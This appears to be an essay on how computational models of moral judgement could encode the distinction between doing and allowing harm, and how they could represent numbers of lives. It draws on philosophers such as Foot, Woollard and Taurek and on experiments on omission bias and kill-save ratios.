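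Foot treated a harm as the end of a sequence of events, and asked whether the victim dies from "a sequence that we originate or one that we allow to continue". Someone does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Someone allows harm by failing to stop a sequence, or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back. The ventilator is such an obstacle, because it holds back the patient's illness. So on the usual reading of Foot, both the doctor and the intruder merely allow him to die, but this is hard to believe of the intruder.

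Warren Quinn looked instead at the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. On his definition, she does the harm (positive agency) if that contribution is an action, and allows it (negative agency) if it is a failure to act. The rescue worker who drives past Charlie allows his death, because her driving contributes to it only by explaining why she doesn't stop. Flipping a switch contributes directly, so by Quinn's definition the doctor and the intruder both kill. He suspected that some withdrawals of help needed "special amendments", but he never supplied them.

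Jonathan Bennett proposed counting the ways the agent could have moved at the time. If most of them would have avoided the result, she is positively relevant to it, which is Bennett's version of doing. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because most other movements would have left it alive. Someone who fails to lift it out of the path of a car is negatively relevant. Almost any other movement by the doctor or the intruder would have left the ventilator running, so Bennett's count also puts both on the side of doing.

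Quinn gave a counterexample to Bennett's account. If Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would save Bill, so Bennett's account implies that Henry does harm if he does not move, although most people would say that he lets Bill die. Bennett replied that a person can do harm by keeping still. A man who finds himself sitting on someone's chest, and stays there until she suffocates, surely does more than let her die.

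Woollard builds on Foot's idea of sequences and tries to add a way to tell whether the agent's conduct is part of the sequence or only a background condition for it, which Foot left out. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains it, some facts are substantial, meaning they are suited to be links in a sequence. The fact that someone pushed a boulder is one example. The absence of a barrier is not normally substantial, so it is a mere condition. But if the barrier belonged to the victim, its absence counts as part of the sequence, and whoever removed it did the harm.

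This makes ownership decisive in the ventilator case. If the hospital owns the ventilator and the doctor acts for the hospital, she allows the death by withdrawing what was the hospital's to provide. The intruder does harm, because he has no such claim on the machine and takes away protection to which the patient presumably has a better claim. If the patient had bought the ventilator, a doctor who switched it off against his wishes would also be doing harm.

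McMahan reaches the same verdicts with a different test. Removing a barrier merely allows harm if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs more from her to keep working or is not yet in operation. (One member of a team can count as acting for another.)

| Account | Doctor | Intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foot, on the usual reading | Allows | Allows |
| Quinn | Does | Does |
| Bennett | Does | Does |
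| McMahan | Allows | Does |
| Woollard | Allows, if the ventilator is the hospital's | Does |

To answer the objection that people call the intruder a killer only because he is malicious, Woollard gives two cases in which the motive is the same. In both, someone has jumped from a burning building towards a safety net, and a man drags the net away to catch his wife, who is trapped in another building. Woollard thinks he allows the jumper to die if the net is his own, but does the harm if it is the jumper's. Samuel Rickless disagrees, and holds that a passer-by who moves a net from under one person to save five merely allows the one to die. Other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a third category, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Barry and colleagues (2014) in which ordinary people seemed to do so too. A model of how people judge may therefore need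 three values for this variable instead of two.

### Why "action or omission" is a different variable

Doing harm rather than allowing it is not the same as acting rather than failing to act, although it is much easier to tell whether someone acted, since this can often be observed directly. Someone who phones her lawyer to cancel a regular payment to a famine charity acts, but she only allows a child to starve. Conversely, Foot noted that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it, rather than just allowing it to be spoiled.

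Woollard suggests that both variables matter morally. If the owner of the safety net pulls it away because the heat might damage its expensive frame, many people would call that murder, but they would not say the same of an owner who refused to put his net there in the first place. On her definition both owners allow the death, but only one acts. A model with a single variable must either treat the two owners alike or fail to distinguish the doctor from the intruder.

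### What the variable changes in a verdict

James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Most people struggle to find a moral difference between Smith and Jones.

Quinn thought such cases were irrelevant to the doctrine, which is about how much it takes to justify an act. He compared it with privacy. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a neighbour, and may be worse. Likewise, killing may need a stronger justification than letting die, even if unjustified cases of the two are equally bad.

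This affects where the variable goes in a model. If "does the harm" adds two points to a wrongness score, Smith always scores worse than Jones. If it instead raises the number of lives an act must save before the model permits it, Smith and Jones can score the same, because neither saves anyone. The model still permits the rescue worker to drive past Charlie but not to push the boulder.

The switch case fits this second design better than it first appears to. The bystander who diverts the trolley kills one person instead of letting five die, and most people approve, so doing harm is not ruled out. But Frances Kamm asks what he should do if there are five people on each track. If doing harm and allowing it were equally bad, it would make no difference whether he diverted the trolley, yet it seems plain that he must leave it alone.

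### Omission bias

Psychologists call the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions "omission bias". The name implies a mistake, but the experiments cannot show that the tendency is one. In the classic study, by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), participants compared active and passive versions of the same harm side by side. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, report that participants who judged the action morally worse were also more likely to say that it did more to cause the harm. Most of these participants gave that causal difference as their reason.

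Seeing both versions together might prompt people to look for a difference. In *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman therefore repeated one of the experiments with 313 participants, with different people judging different versions, and found the effect again.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested whether people judge doing harm to be worse than letting it happen, using stories in which the agent sacrifices one person to save five. Each pair of stories differed only in whether the agent acted or failed to act, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, or whether the agent touched the victim. In one action-omission pair, Ed is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging out of the side of his car. If he doesn't slow down, the cord will knock a climber off the roadside and down a cliff. Jack is making the same drive, but the climber is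 already about to fall and could save himself by grabbing the cord if Jack slowed down. Neither man slows down. Participants judged actions like Ed's to be worse than omissions like Jack's, and when asked to explain their answers, a large majority cited the difference between acting and not acting.

People may have a moral rule that distinguishes actions from omissions, or they may simply see actions as more causal than omissions and condemn those who cause harm. Cushman and Young tried to separate these explanations by rewriting the stories with little at stake. A rock replaced the climber, and a trip to the theatre replaced the five sick people. Twenty participants judged the original stories and another twenty judged the harmless versions, on scales from 1 to 7. For permissibility, 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. For cause and intention, 1 meant "very much" and 7 "not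 at all".

| Average rating | Lives at stake: action | Lives at stake: omission | Objects at stake: action | Objects at stake: omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissibility | 3.74 | 4.58 | 4.13 | 4.11 |
| Role in causing the outcome | 2.27 | 4.20 | 1.80 | 3.79 |
| Intention to bring it about | 3.40 | 4.80 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

Participants rated a driver who knocked a rock off a cliff as much more of a cause than one who let it fall, though nobody thought it wrong to knock a rock off a cliff. The gap was about two points whether or not a life was at stake, so people do not need a moral rule to treat actions as more causal than omissions.

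In a second experiment, 500 people rated the wrongness of selfish acts, such as a burglar knocking a barrel into a bystander in order to escape. Cushman and Young reasoned that if the distinction depends on causation, it should appear in accidents, where the agent causes harm without meaning to, and disappear in failed attempts, where no harm occurs. On a scale where 7 was the worst, actions scored 2.73 and omissions 2.41 for accidents, compared with 4.86 and 5.15 for attempts. This is roughly what they predicted, but the differences are small. Even in the ordinary version, with both harm and intent, actions scored only 0.17 higher than omissions. The theory also does not explain why attempts by omission were rated slightly worse than attempts by action.

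Their last experiment reused the life-and-death stories. The gap between actions and omissions was wider when participants decided how much punishment the agent deserved (1.34 points) than when they judged how wrong the behaviour was (0.97). That fits the theory, because earlier work found that people put more weight on causation when they punish. Cushman and Young acknowledge that participants might also have been following the law, which punishes harmful omissions less often.

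If Cushman and Young are right, a descriptive model could replace the variable for action or omission with two graded ones, one for how much the agent caused the harm and one for how much she intended it. A yes-or-no variable for causation would fit the data badly, because participants on average rated the omissions close to 4, which meant that the agent had played "some" role.

Ratings of causation also depend on moral judgement. In an experiment by Mark Alicke, people considered a speeding driver more of a cause of a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found that moral appraisals also affect whether people describe behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone may call the intruder's act "killing" partly because they have already condemned him, much as people who disapprove of an act may see more harm in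 it.

### How large and how general the effect is

In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average gap between actions and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of their tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, though the effect remained after most corrections for this bias.

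The gap in perceived wrongness between actions and omissions also varies with the offence. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, the average wrongness ratings for injuring someone were 19.96 by action and 11.81 by omission. For euthanasia they were 17.54 and 12.55. For an offence involving marijuana they were 4.89 and 3.30, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages exclude anyone who saw nothing wrong with either version of an offence.

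The meta-analysis found weaker effects for people's own decisions than for their judgements of morality and blame, and the laboratory experiment in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in how generously people chose to behave. A model fitted to what people condemn may therefore predict their behaviour poorly.

Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue in *Is There Really an Omission Effect?* that earlier studies did not make sure that the action and the omission broke equivalent rules. There is a strong rule against pushing people off cliffs, but it is less clear that any rule requires a driver to slow down for a stranger. When they gave both versions an equivalent rule, the omission effect disappeared, even when the agent foresaw and intended the bad result.

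If that holds up, part of the apparent sensitivity to omissions is sensitivity to duties. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown breaks a rule that doesn't apply to a tourist on the beach. The meta-analysis offers some support, since it found signs that the agent's role responsibility changes the size of the effect. A model would then do better with a separate input for whether the agent had a duty to help. The evidence isn't strong enough to drop the distinction between doing harm and letting it happen, particularly because the rock stories show a causal difference where no one breaks any rule.

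### Encoding the variable as a flag or a comparison

The simplest encoding is a flag that an annotator sets to "does" or "allows". The flag works if everyone applies the same definition, but two careful annotators could easily disagree about the ventilator case. One who follows Quinn would mark the doctor "does", and one who follows McMahan would mark her "allows". Annotators would agree more often on a flag for "acts" or "omits", but that flag would record a different distinction.

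A program can work out whether an agent did harm or allowed it by comparing what happened with a default course of events. It simulates the situation twice, once with the agent's actual conduct and once with the default in its place. If the victim is harmed only in the first run, the agent did the harm. If the victim is harmed in both runs, but the agent had an option that would have saved him, the agent allowed the harm.

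The obvious default is that the agent does not exist, a test the philosopher Shelly Kagan considered. In the ventilator case, it can distinguish the doctor from the intruder. If the doctor had never existed and nobody else would have connected the patient, he would have died anyway, so she allows his death. Without the intruder he would have lived, so the intruder does the harm. But if a colleague would have connected the patient in her place, the same test implies that the doctor kills him.

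In Kagan's own counterexample, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king did the harm, when he plainly only allowed it. The test handles this case correctly if the default is instead that the agent is present but temporarily unable to act, because the brother would still have starved.

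Neither default gives the right answer when there is a backup killer. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, watches, ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died even if Sassan had been unable to act, so the comparison classes the shooting as letting die. The simple definition of harm had the same problem with Batman's heart attack.

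Woollard suggests applying the comparison to the agent's behaviour instead of to the death, which a program could do. The program would first find the agent's most direct contribution, which here is that Sassan pulled the trigger, and then check whether that would still be true if Sassan did not exist. It would not, so his contribution is an action. If he had stood by while Baxter fired, his contribution would have been that he did not stop Baxter. That would still be true if Sassan did not exist, so it would be an inaction. The repaired test handles the assassins correctly, but it only distinguishes action from inaction, so it still cannot separate the doctor from the intruder.

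A fuzzy model could turn Bennett's count into a matter of degree. If the doctor has ten buttons within reach and only one stops the ventilator, nine-tenths of her options avoid the death, so pressing that button could count as "doing" harm to degree 0.9. But that number depends on how many buttons there are. With two it would be 0.5, and hardly anyone would think the doctor less responsible for stopping the ventilator.

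### Tracking causes with the event calculus

The event calculus uses logical rules to describe how events change the facts of a situation over time. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, used it so that the program would have to derive what an agent had caused from a description of the situation, instead of having this specified in advance.

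The description contains facts that can change, such as "the train is on section 0 of the main track", and events that change them. Each event has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen. Some events are actions, and need an agent to choose them. Others are automatic, and happen as soon as their preconditions hold. In the switch case, the program derives the following:

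- At time 0, the bystander throws the switch, which puts the train on the side track.
- From time 1 to time 3, the automatic event "run" moves the train along one section at a time.
- At time 4, the train and the man are on the same section, so the automatic event "crash" occurs and he is no longer alive.

Each step supplies a precondition for the next, so the program can trace the death back to the switch, and it infers that the death is a consequence of throwing the switch.

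A different rule applies to the five survivors, because their crash never happens. One event prevents a second if the first removes a precondition of some step leading to the second, all the other preconditions hold, and the second does not occur. Throwing the switch meets all three conditions. Without the requirement that the other preconditions hold, a driver who brakes on an empty road would count as preventing a collision.

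This program makes the agent choose exactly one of two actions, pushing or switching, so it never evaluates standing by while five people die. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, filled this gap by adding omissions. An agent omits an action when the action is possible, no higher-priority event blocks it, and the agent doesn't perform it. Each omission belongs to a particular action, so a bystander who does nothing omits both to switch and to push. An omission's effects are the reverse of the action's. For instance, omitting to turn off a light has the effect that the light is still on.

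The later program also distinguishes results that follow automatically from results that depend on someone's choice. If John harms Sam, he causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms him, John only "enables" what Pat does. (This is not Foot's sense of enabling, which was removing an obstacle.)

A designer could describe the ventilator in these terms, with suffocation as an automatic event that happens soon after the machine stops. The program would then derive that the doctor causes the death, and so does the intruder. If a nurse notices in time and doesn't switch the machine back on, her omission also causes the death. The program can still distinguish the nurse, because her causal chain begins with an omission. But it can't distinguish the doctor from the intruder unless the designer adds facts about who provided or owns the ventilator, and a rule that uses them.

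Berreby and colleagues then test each causal link against alternative versions of the story. One test reverses a single choice, keeps every other choice that is still possible, and checks whether the outcome changes. If the reversal makes a new action possible, they assume that no one takes it, because "Omissions are considered the default."

In the case of Sassan and Baxter, the program can establish that Sassan's shot caused Victor's death without any comparison, which is an advantage over the simpler encoding. When the test removes Sassan's shot, the default keeps Baxter from firing, since that would be a new action, and Victor lives. If Baxter is replaced with an automatic gun, the gun fires without anyone choosing to fire it, and Victor dies anyway. Berreby and colleagues say that responsibility tends to be lower when the outcome would have happened whatever anyone chose, though they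 doubt that this could excuse a gangster whose boss had other killers available. It is hard to see why Sassan should be less responsible because his backup is a device rather than a person.

### A default for a machine that never stops

For a person, there is usually a natural default, which is to stay out of it. Kamm holds that, except where there is a backup cause, the right baseline is whatever would happen if the agent did not intervene. Many machines have no such state. Imagine software that runs a ventilator by sending a "pump" signal every few seconds. The hospital's power is failing, and the software stops sending the signal to one patient so that there is enough electricity for five others. The patient dies. Whether the software did this harm or allowed it depends on the default:

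| Default | The patient under the default | Verdict on the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It carries on as it was a moment ago | Lives | Does harm |
| It crashes and sends nothing | Dies | Allows harm |
| The hospital never installed it, and a nurse pumps by hand | Lives | Does harm |
| It follows a hospital rule that favours the larger group | Dies | Allows harm |

Labelling the software's conduct as action or omission doesn't help either, because the label depends on how the ventilator is built. Not sending a signal that the ventilator needs in order to pump looks like an omission, but the same decision would be an action if the ventilator were built to pump until it received a "stop" signal. In the event calculus, the first version of the software omits to pump and the second performs a stop, although the patients, the power supply and the reasons are the same. A model that demands a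 stronger justification for actions might therefore permit the decision on the first ventilator and forbid it on the second.

A designer could exploit this, and so could a program that searches for the option with the lowest penalty. People already behave this way. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which participants divided money, and doing nothing led to a selfish division. Participants chose to do nothing more often when someone else could punish them. A program penalised only for harmful actions could similarly avoid the penalty by letting a timer run out instead of sending a command.

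A safer default would be based on what the patient is entitled to. For example, a connected patient would stay connected unless the hospital's rules allowed disconnection. The verdict would then be the same for both ventilators. But someone has to decide what patients are entitled to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argued in a 2023 paper that how the distinction between doing harm and letting it happen applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that do not exist yet.

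A machine may not deserve the same permission to allow harm as a person. Kamm notes that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines as much as to people, but reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not. People are allowed to decline to help partly because a duty to prevent every harm would leave them no life of their own. The ventilator software has no such life, so if it is allowed to let a patient die, there must be another justification, such as the needs of the other five.

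## How the number of people affected is represented

When the ventilator software lets one patient die, the best defence of that choice is that the electricity keeps five others alive. To assess that defence, a model needs to represent how many people die because of the act and how many live because of it. It could store these as two counts, but it must still compare them, and the method of comparison can change the verdict.

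### Differences, ratios, curves and words

Suppose one act kills one person to save five, and another kills 100 to save 500. If a model subtracts the number killed from the number saved, the acts score 4 and 400. If it divides the number saved by the number killed, both score 5.

Other encodings compress large numbers before comparing them. A logarithm to base 10 turns 1, 10 and 100 into 0, 1 and 2, so every tenfold increase counts as one step. Subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of the ratio, so a model that compares numbers this way ranks acts exactly as a model that uses the ratio does. A program called MoralDM uses a coarser version of this method and compares orders of magnitude. A power function with an exponent below 1 compresses large numbers less severely than a logarithm.

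The model could also compare the groups using the word "many". It would take how far each group counts as "many" from the earlier curve, which rises from 0 at one person to 1 at eleven.

| Encoding | Kill 1 to save 5 | Kill 100 to save 500 | Kill 99 to save 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 4 | 400 | 1 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 1.01 |
| Difference of logarithms | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Difference of powers (exponent 0.32) | 0.67 | 2.94 | 0.01 |
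| Difference in degree of "many" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are a serious defect. A hundred people and five hundred people are both fully "many", so a model that has only the word cannot represent that the second act saves more people than it kills. If the line is stretched to reach 1 at 1,001 people, small numbers become hard to distinguish instead, because five people are "many" only to degree 0.004, barely more than one person. A logarithmic scale can avoid both problems. If the degree of "many" is the base-10 logarithm of the count divided by 3, it reaches 1 at a thousand people. Up to that point, the difference between two groups depends only on the ratio of their sizes, so the first two acts both get a difference of 0.23.

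### What people's judgements follow

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, tested whether people's judgements depend on the difference or the ratio between the number of people saved and the number killed. In their first study, a man can save people from a terrorist attack only through a plan that kills bystanders. Each of 110 participants read one version and rated their confidence that he should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). The average rating was −2.23 for killing 99 to save 100, 0.11 for killing one to save two, and 2.20 for killing one to save 100. The first two plans each save one more person than they kill, so the difference cannot explain why their ratings differ.

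They then held the ratio of people saved to people killed at two and varied the difference between the two numbers. Killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200 averaged −0.16, 0.00 and 0.27, a spread that could easily be due to chance. In a more detailed story, a rocket can destroy a missile heading for a house but will kill people in a field below. The averages were higher (2.00, 2.30 and 1.85) but again differed little. These two studies could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so the difference may still matter a little.

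A model can also subtract while giving extra weight to the people it kills. If each of those deaths counts as much as *w* lives saved, then

score = number saved − *w* × number killed.

The score is above zero exactly when the ratio of saved to killed is greater than *w*, so this formula and a ratio with a cutoff at *w* always give the same verdict. They differ in how strongly they favour the act. With *w* at 1.5, killing 1 to save 2 scores 0.5 and killing 100 to save 200 scores 50, but the ratio is 2 in both cases. Confidence in the missile story did not rise in this way, which supports the ratio.

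It is less clear why people would care about the ratio. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that killing 100 to save 200 might look like a hundred separate trades of one for two. Or people may perceive numbers roughly logarithmically, in which case their sensitivity to the ratio reflects how they perceive quantities of any kind rather than a moral principle.

Numbers mattered less than this in other experiments. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, gave 71 students 14 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby before soldiers find a group of hidden villagers. Willingness to do the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.45 with six people at risk and 0.54 with 20. A more vivid description of the act, such as one mentioning the baby's struggle to breathe, lowered willingness to 0.37, so a sentence or so of description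 had about as much effect as putting 14 more people at risk. Students also differed widely. Those who relied more on intuition than on deliberation were less willing to do the harm, as were those who agreed more strongly with rules against harming people. A model that gives numbers one fixed weight might therefore fit the students' average response but match few of them individually.

Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, varied both the number of people affected and what happens to them. In one story, a prime minister opens a dam, which sends water to one tribe and leaves the ten members of another to die of thirst. The tribe she helps has 1, 5, 20 or 100 members. In some versions they would have died without the water, and in others they are already fine and the water makes them healthier. Across stories about people, animals and plants, 432 participants rated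 the act as more justified when it helped more of them, but the number helped explained only about 6% of the variance. Whether the act saved lives or improved them explained 25%.

The number of people helped also had no detectable effect on how responsible participants held the agent for the ten deaths. A descriptive model should therefore probably use the numbers to calculate whether an act is justified, but not to assign responsibility for the harm.

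In a second experiment, Engelmann and Waldmann asked 250 new participants to put values on groups of people, fish and roses in various states, with one healthy chimpanzee set at 1,000. These values predicted the earlier ratings of justification moderately well, but they did not reliably rise with group size. *Psychological Value Theory* similarly reports that the value people put on lives depends heavily on whose lives they are and hardly at all on how many there are.

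This seems to conflict with the results for Harry's plan, but the difference in task may explain why. Someone who values a group of 20 on its own has no other number to compare it with, whereas Harry's plan gives two. Another of Bartels's experiments supports this explanation. Participants rated officials in seven problems, some of them about fish, trees or jobs. In one problem, an official refuses to use a vaccine, and 600 children die of a disease. Another official uses it, knowing that it will kill 480 children. When participants saw one official at a time, they approved of the harmful action about as much as of doing nothing in problems where they held that no benefit could justify the harm (4.30 and 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 8). When many of the same participants later saw both officials together, they strongly preferred the action in all seven problems. Landy, Lemli and colleagues also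 found, in *Moral preference reversals*, that people's ranking of two sacrificial acts can reverse between separate and joint judgements. A model fitted to separate ratings may therefore rank options wrongly when it has to choose between them.

### Stakes and effort

Greene's theory that accepting a sacrifice takes deliberate effort may hold only when the number of people saved is modest. In *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) put participants under time pressure or a mental load. When killing one person saved 500, more participants accepted it, and neither pressure nor load made a difference. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of these scenarios, as in Bartels's scenario with the baby, the victim would have died along with everyone else if the agent had done nothing. That makes the killing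 easier to accept whatever the ratio.

By contrast, Wu, Ren and colleagues propose in *Resource-rational moral judgment* that people follow simple rules when little is at stake and turn to more effortful reasoning when the stakes are high. In their triage story, a doctor faces a line of ten patients, and the first in line is never the sickest. Making all the symptoms more severe lowered the acceptability of treating the first patient first from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and raised the acceptability of treating someone else first from 4.2 to 5.4. In another story, a stranger offers Hank money to paint ten of his neighbours' front doors blue. Taking the offer was more acceptable for $5 million (5.3) than for $50,000 (4.4).

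Wu and colleagues kept the number of people at ten throughout, so these results concern severity and money. They also did not measure effort. The gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one stayed constant, but participants may have thought that the same gap matters more when someone could die. If so, they would have given these ratings without changing their method of reasoning.

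### Large tolls and large shares

The exponent of 0.32 in the table comes from research on how people perceive the death tolls of wars, which Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) describe in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. With that exponent, a war that kills nine times as many people seems only about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) They call this loss of sensitivity "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with brightness, where a change that is obvious in dim light is hard to see in strong light. When participants saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, so perceived size rose almost in proportion to the toll. A modeller who builds 0.32 into a program is therefore copying a reaction to one way of presenting the figures.

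Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested how the share of people saved affects judgement. They asked 162 students whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 refugees alive. The students chose to send it 93% of the time when a camp held 11,000 people, but only 59% of the time when it held 250,000. In a further experiment, students set the minimum number of lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Most set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people, and their median rose from 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year to 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students ranked three treatments side by side, over 60% favoured the one that saved the most lives, although it saved the smallest share.

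The effect has not replicated consistently. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 participants. They replicated the result for the planes twice. In all three repeats of the other experiment, which had compared aid to the two sizes of camp indirectly, participants preferred to save the smaller share, the opposite of the original result.

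The word "many" has the same ambiguity, because it can refer to a large number or a large share. The 1,500 refugees are a large number in either camp, but only a small share of the 250,000 in the larger one. A designer who defines "many" as a fuzzy set has to decide whether its scale is a count or a percentage. For a prescriptive model, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' own view that "a life is a life" seems right, because the refugees in the large camp have as much to lose as those in the small one.

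### Whether the numbers should count at all

Most people want to save the larger group. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected nearly 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Visitors to their website spared the larger group about 50 percentage points more often than the smaller one, and only the preference for people over animals was stronger. The groups had at most five members, so the survey did not test how people choose between large groups.

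The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers should count in this way. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needed all of it, or five other people, who each needed a fifth. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance. He argued that David would do nothing wrong by keeping the drug if it were his, so it cannot be wrong for someone else to give it to him. He also argued that losses do not add up across people, because if the five died, nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's would be.

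Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that people may give special weight to their own survival, but a stranger handing out the drug has no such reason to favour David. He also thought that total suffering can be worse even if no single person feels all of it. On equal concern, he wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

T. M. Scanlon later gave an argument for saving the larger group that does not depend on adding up lives. If one person is on each side, a coin toss is fair. If a second person then joins one side and the agent still tosses a coin, her presence has not affected what he does, and she could complain that her life has counted for nothing. A follower of Taurek can answer that it has counted, since the coin gives her the same chance as everyone else. A weighted lottery is a compromise that would give the five a five-sixths chance of getting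 the drug.

A model of Parfit's position must represent how many people are on each side, while a model of Taurek's needs to represent only whether anyone is. A model that uses a weighted lottery would output probabilities instead of a verdict. Parfit seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute is about whom to rescue. Someone who agrees that five people outweigh one in a rescue can still deny that saving five lives justifies killing someone.

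### Thresholds and catastrophes

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even if they lead to the best result. Threshold deontology holds that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, but becomes permissible when enough is at stake. The threshold can be a difference between the good and the harm or a ratio of one to the other. Philosophers usually illustrate the view with the destruction of a city, and psychologists have tested it with larger disasters. Bartels cites a study by Nichols and Mallon in which pushing a man to his death would save billions of people from a virus. Although 68% of participants said that pushing him broke a moral rule, only 24% said it was wrong, all things considered.

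Ryazanov and colleagues argue that ordinary people have much lower thresholds, which differ from person to person. In the study about Harry, 27% were in favour of killing 99 to save 100, 48% of killing one to save two, and 80% of killing one to save 100. They conclude that only threshold deontology fits the whole pattern. But each participant saw only one version, so a mix of people who judge in different ways would fit the results too. Perhaps a quarter would always save the larger number, a fifth would never kill, and only the rest have thresholds. The gradual rise in support also doesn't show that any one person's judgement changes gradually, because people with sharp thresholds in different places would produce the same curve.

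A sharp threshold is awkward in a program. Suppose a model forbids killing an innocent person unless this saves at least 1,000 others. The killing is forbidden when 999 people are in danger and allowed when there is one more, although the two situations are almost the same. Worse, as the legal philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out, an agent who finds 999 people in danger could drag in a bystander to bring the total to 1,000, and would then be allowed to kill one person to save them.

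A fuzzy model could replace the cutoff with a graded term, "catastrophic", whose degree rises linearly from 0 at 100 deaths to 1 at 1,900. A toll of 1,000 is then catastrophic to degree 0.5, and one more death adds only about 0.0006. This removes the jump if the model outputs a degree of permissibility, but defuzzification restores it if the model must decide whether to act. A model that acts whenever the degree is at least 0.5 has its threshold at exactly 1,000 deaths, which Alexander's agent can still exploit.

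The designer still has to choose where the line starts and stops, as with "many", because a line in another place would be just as smooth. Some threshold deontologists would also reject the grading itself. Charles Fried, whom Bartels quotes, accepted that killing an innocent person might be justified to save a whole nation, but denied that this makes right and wrong a matter of degree. He held that "the concept of the catastrophic is a distinct concept", for situations where the usual moral categories no longer apply.

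### Uncertain deaths

In most real decisions, nobody knows exactly how many people will die. The standard remedy is to multiply each number by its probability, which gives Ryazanov and colleagues' expected ratio:

(number saved × probability of saving them) / (number killed × probability of killing them).

A 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five has the same expected ratio of people killed to people saved as certainly killing one to save five. In the missile story, participants judged the two similarly, at 3.17 and 2.81. Across 616 participants, the probability of the harm had no reliable effect when the expected ratio was held constant.

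Participants were much less willing to fire the rocket when the benefit was uncertain. In these cases, the rocket would certainly kill people in the field, but the missile might miss the house even if the rocket wasn't fired. When the missile was certain to hit, 84% of participants were in favour of firing the rocket. When it had only a 1% chance of hitting, 40% were in favour, although the house held a hundred times as many people and the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost was therefore the same. A model that used only this ratio would not predict the difference, so it needs the probability of the benefit as a separate input.

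The number of people affected, even when weighted by probability, may not capture what people are judging. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* reports that people judge a rise in the chance of harm from 25% to 50% differently from a rise from 50% to 75%. In the seven studies of *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, participants replaced outcomes that the story called certain with their own estimates, which affected their moral judgements. For example, someone who doubts that a man's body can stop a trolley is judging a different outcome from the "five saved" in the model's input.

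### Deaths, injuries and costs on one scale

A count of people affected treats a death and a bruise alike. A model can instead give each outcome a severity, such as 1 for a death, 0.3 for a lost leg and 0.0001 for a bruise, and add up the severities. Some evidence suggests that people use a common scale of this kind. According to *Psychological Value Theory*, the same model of how people compare values predicts their choices about both lives and economic goods.

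But with these numbers, 10,001 bruises outweigh a death. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is getting agonising electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match, and freeing him at once means interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If his pain counts as 1,000 and each viewer's annoyance as 0.001, adding these up favours leaving him there once the audience passes a million. Most people would free him whatever the size of the audience, and an additive model can't give that answer for every size, whatever positive weights it uses.

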